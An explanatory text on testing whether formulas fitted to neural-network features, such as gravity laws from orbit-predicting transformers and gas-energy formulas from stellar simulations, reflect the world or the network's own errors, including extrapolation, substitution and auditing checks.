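Many formulas agree over a narrow range. Earth's distance from the Sun, r, varies only between about 0.983 and 1.017 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is its average distance. Over that range, the formulas 1/r² and 3 − 2r for the Sun's pull differ by less than 0.001. At the distance of Mars, 1.52 AU, 1/r² gives 0.43, while 3 − 2r gives −0.04, which would mean that the Sun pushes Mars away.

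If a formula stays accurate outside the range of the training data and the network doesn't, the formula has probably left out some of the network's errors, as in the dark matter study. If both fail in the same way, the formula probably reproduces those errors.

The validation data for the solar system were a weak test of this kind, because they covered the same 31 bodies at mostly the same distances, three years later. Lemos and colleagues say their formula could also model the motion of galaxies, but their experiment includes nothing on that scale, so the claim is based on what physicists already know about gravity.

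Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tests orbit-predicting transformers on pairs of test sets that differ in a single property, such as the star's mass, with all other random choices the same. If a formula fails on only one set of a pair, we know which variable it handles badly.

It helps to check how the network itself performs on the new data before testing the formula. Internò and colleagues did this with networks trained on three simulations of gas in and around stars. They used linear readouts to predict the gas's internal energy, and fitted formulas to the readouts of the best networks. P is the pressure, ρ is the density and vᵣ is the speed towards or away from the star's centre.

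| Simulation | Error of the best network on new data | Formula for the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent gas layer | 0.20 | 1.48P |
| Red supergiant star | 0.02 | 1.45P + 0.42ρvᵣ² |
| Supernova explosion | 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2) |

The correct formula for the turbulent layer is 1.5P, so the first result is very good. The supernova formula is useless, because it never exceeds 0.35 however high the pressure gets. None of the networks had learned to predict the supernova well, but PySR returned a neat formula anyway. (The errors of 0.20 and 0.30 are closer than one might hope, so there is no obvious threshold below which a network is good enough.)

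The extra term in the red supergiant formula is harder to judge. Internò and colleagues accept it as a correction for kinetic energy, partly because it has the right units. But internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion. The term may reflect a correlation between the gas's speed and temperature in these simulations. The formula did follow the energy in three later stages of the star's evolution, but the same correlation could have held there.

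### Changed training settings

If a formula describes the world, it should still appear when the network's size, activation function or weight decay changes. If it disappears, the network's design helped produce it. The sine in the nuclear formula is an obvious term to test this way.

The context-length experiment shows why a formula that fails this test can still be true. Gravity was the same at every context length. Changing the context length changed only which true description best matched the transformer's features.

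The result is therefore more useful for generating questions than for rejecting formulas. If two settings give two formulas, researchers can look for a case where the formulas make different predictions and collect data there. For forces and ellipses, that case is a system with two heavy planets.

### Substitution into the network

A formula may match a feature closely but miss the part that the network uses. One can test this by replacing the feature with the formula and measuring the final predictions. If the predictions hardly change, the formula has captured what the later layers use. If they get much worse, the formula has missed something important. If they get closer to the truth, as in the solar system and Lorenz experiments, the formula has filtered out some of the network's mistakes.

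One should do this before any further training, because the rest of the network can learn to compensate for a bad formula.

This test isn't available for a quantity that researchers have only read out from the features, because the network doesn't use the readout to make its predictions. Work by Christou and colleagues suggests that this limitation matters. They trained orbit-predicting transformers with additional readouts for force, energy and angular momentum, which the transformers didn't use when generating orbits. Training on angular momentum improved the predicted orbits, but in general, a better readout of a physical quantity didn't necessarily lead to better long-range predictions.

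The alternative is to change the features and see how the output changes. If a transformer uses a force feature to predict an orbit, increasing that feature by 10% should make the predicted path to the next position bend about 10% more towards the Sun. If the prediction doesn't change, the transformer contains information about the force but doesn't use that feature to predict the orbit.

### When reproducing the mistakes is the aim

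An auditor wants a formula to inherit the network's mistakes, although they have counted against a formula so far. The auditor's aim is to find out what a particular network does, perhaps because a company uses it to set insurance prices, so the error that matters is d(f, n). For network B in the first example, the auditor needs 110/r², because the true law, 100/r², would hide the fault that the audit is meant to find.

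Differences between seeds no longer matter, because the company uses only one of the networks. For inputs outside the training range, the auditor should compare the formula with the network's output instead of with real data. Substituting the formula should leave the predictions unchanged, including the wrong ones.

If a network treats 1% of customers by a different rule, a formula can miss that rule completely and still have an R² of 0.99 overall. An auditor therefore has to check fidelity separately for the groups and situations that matter, and query the network on more inputs where the data contain too few examples.

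The same standard applies to formulas for a language model's arithmetic. If the model did get sums wrong near one particular number, a spike there would be a useful finding, and the auditor could confirm it by testing more sums with nearby numbers. The five force laws are absurd as physics, but they could still help audit the fine-tuned transformer, though only if they predict its output on new examples better than a constant does.
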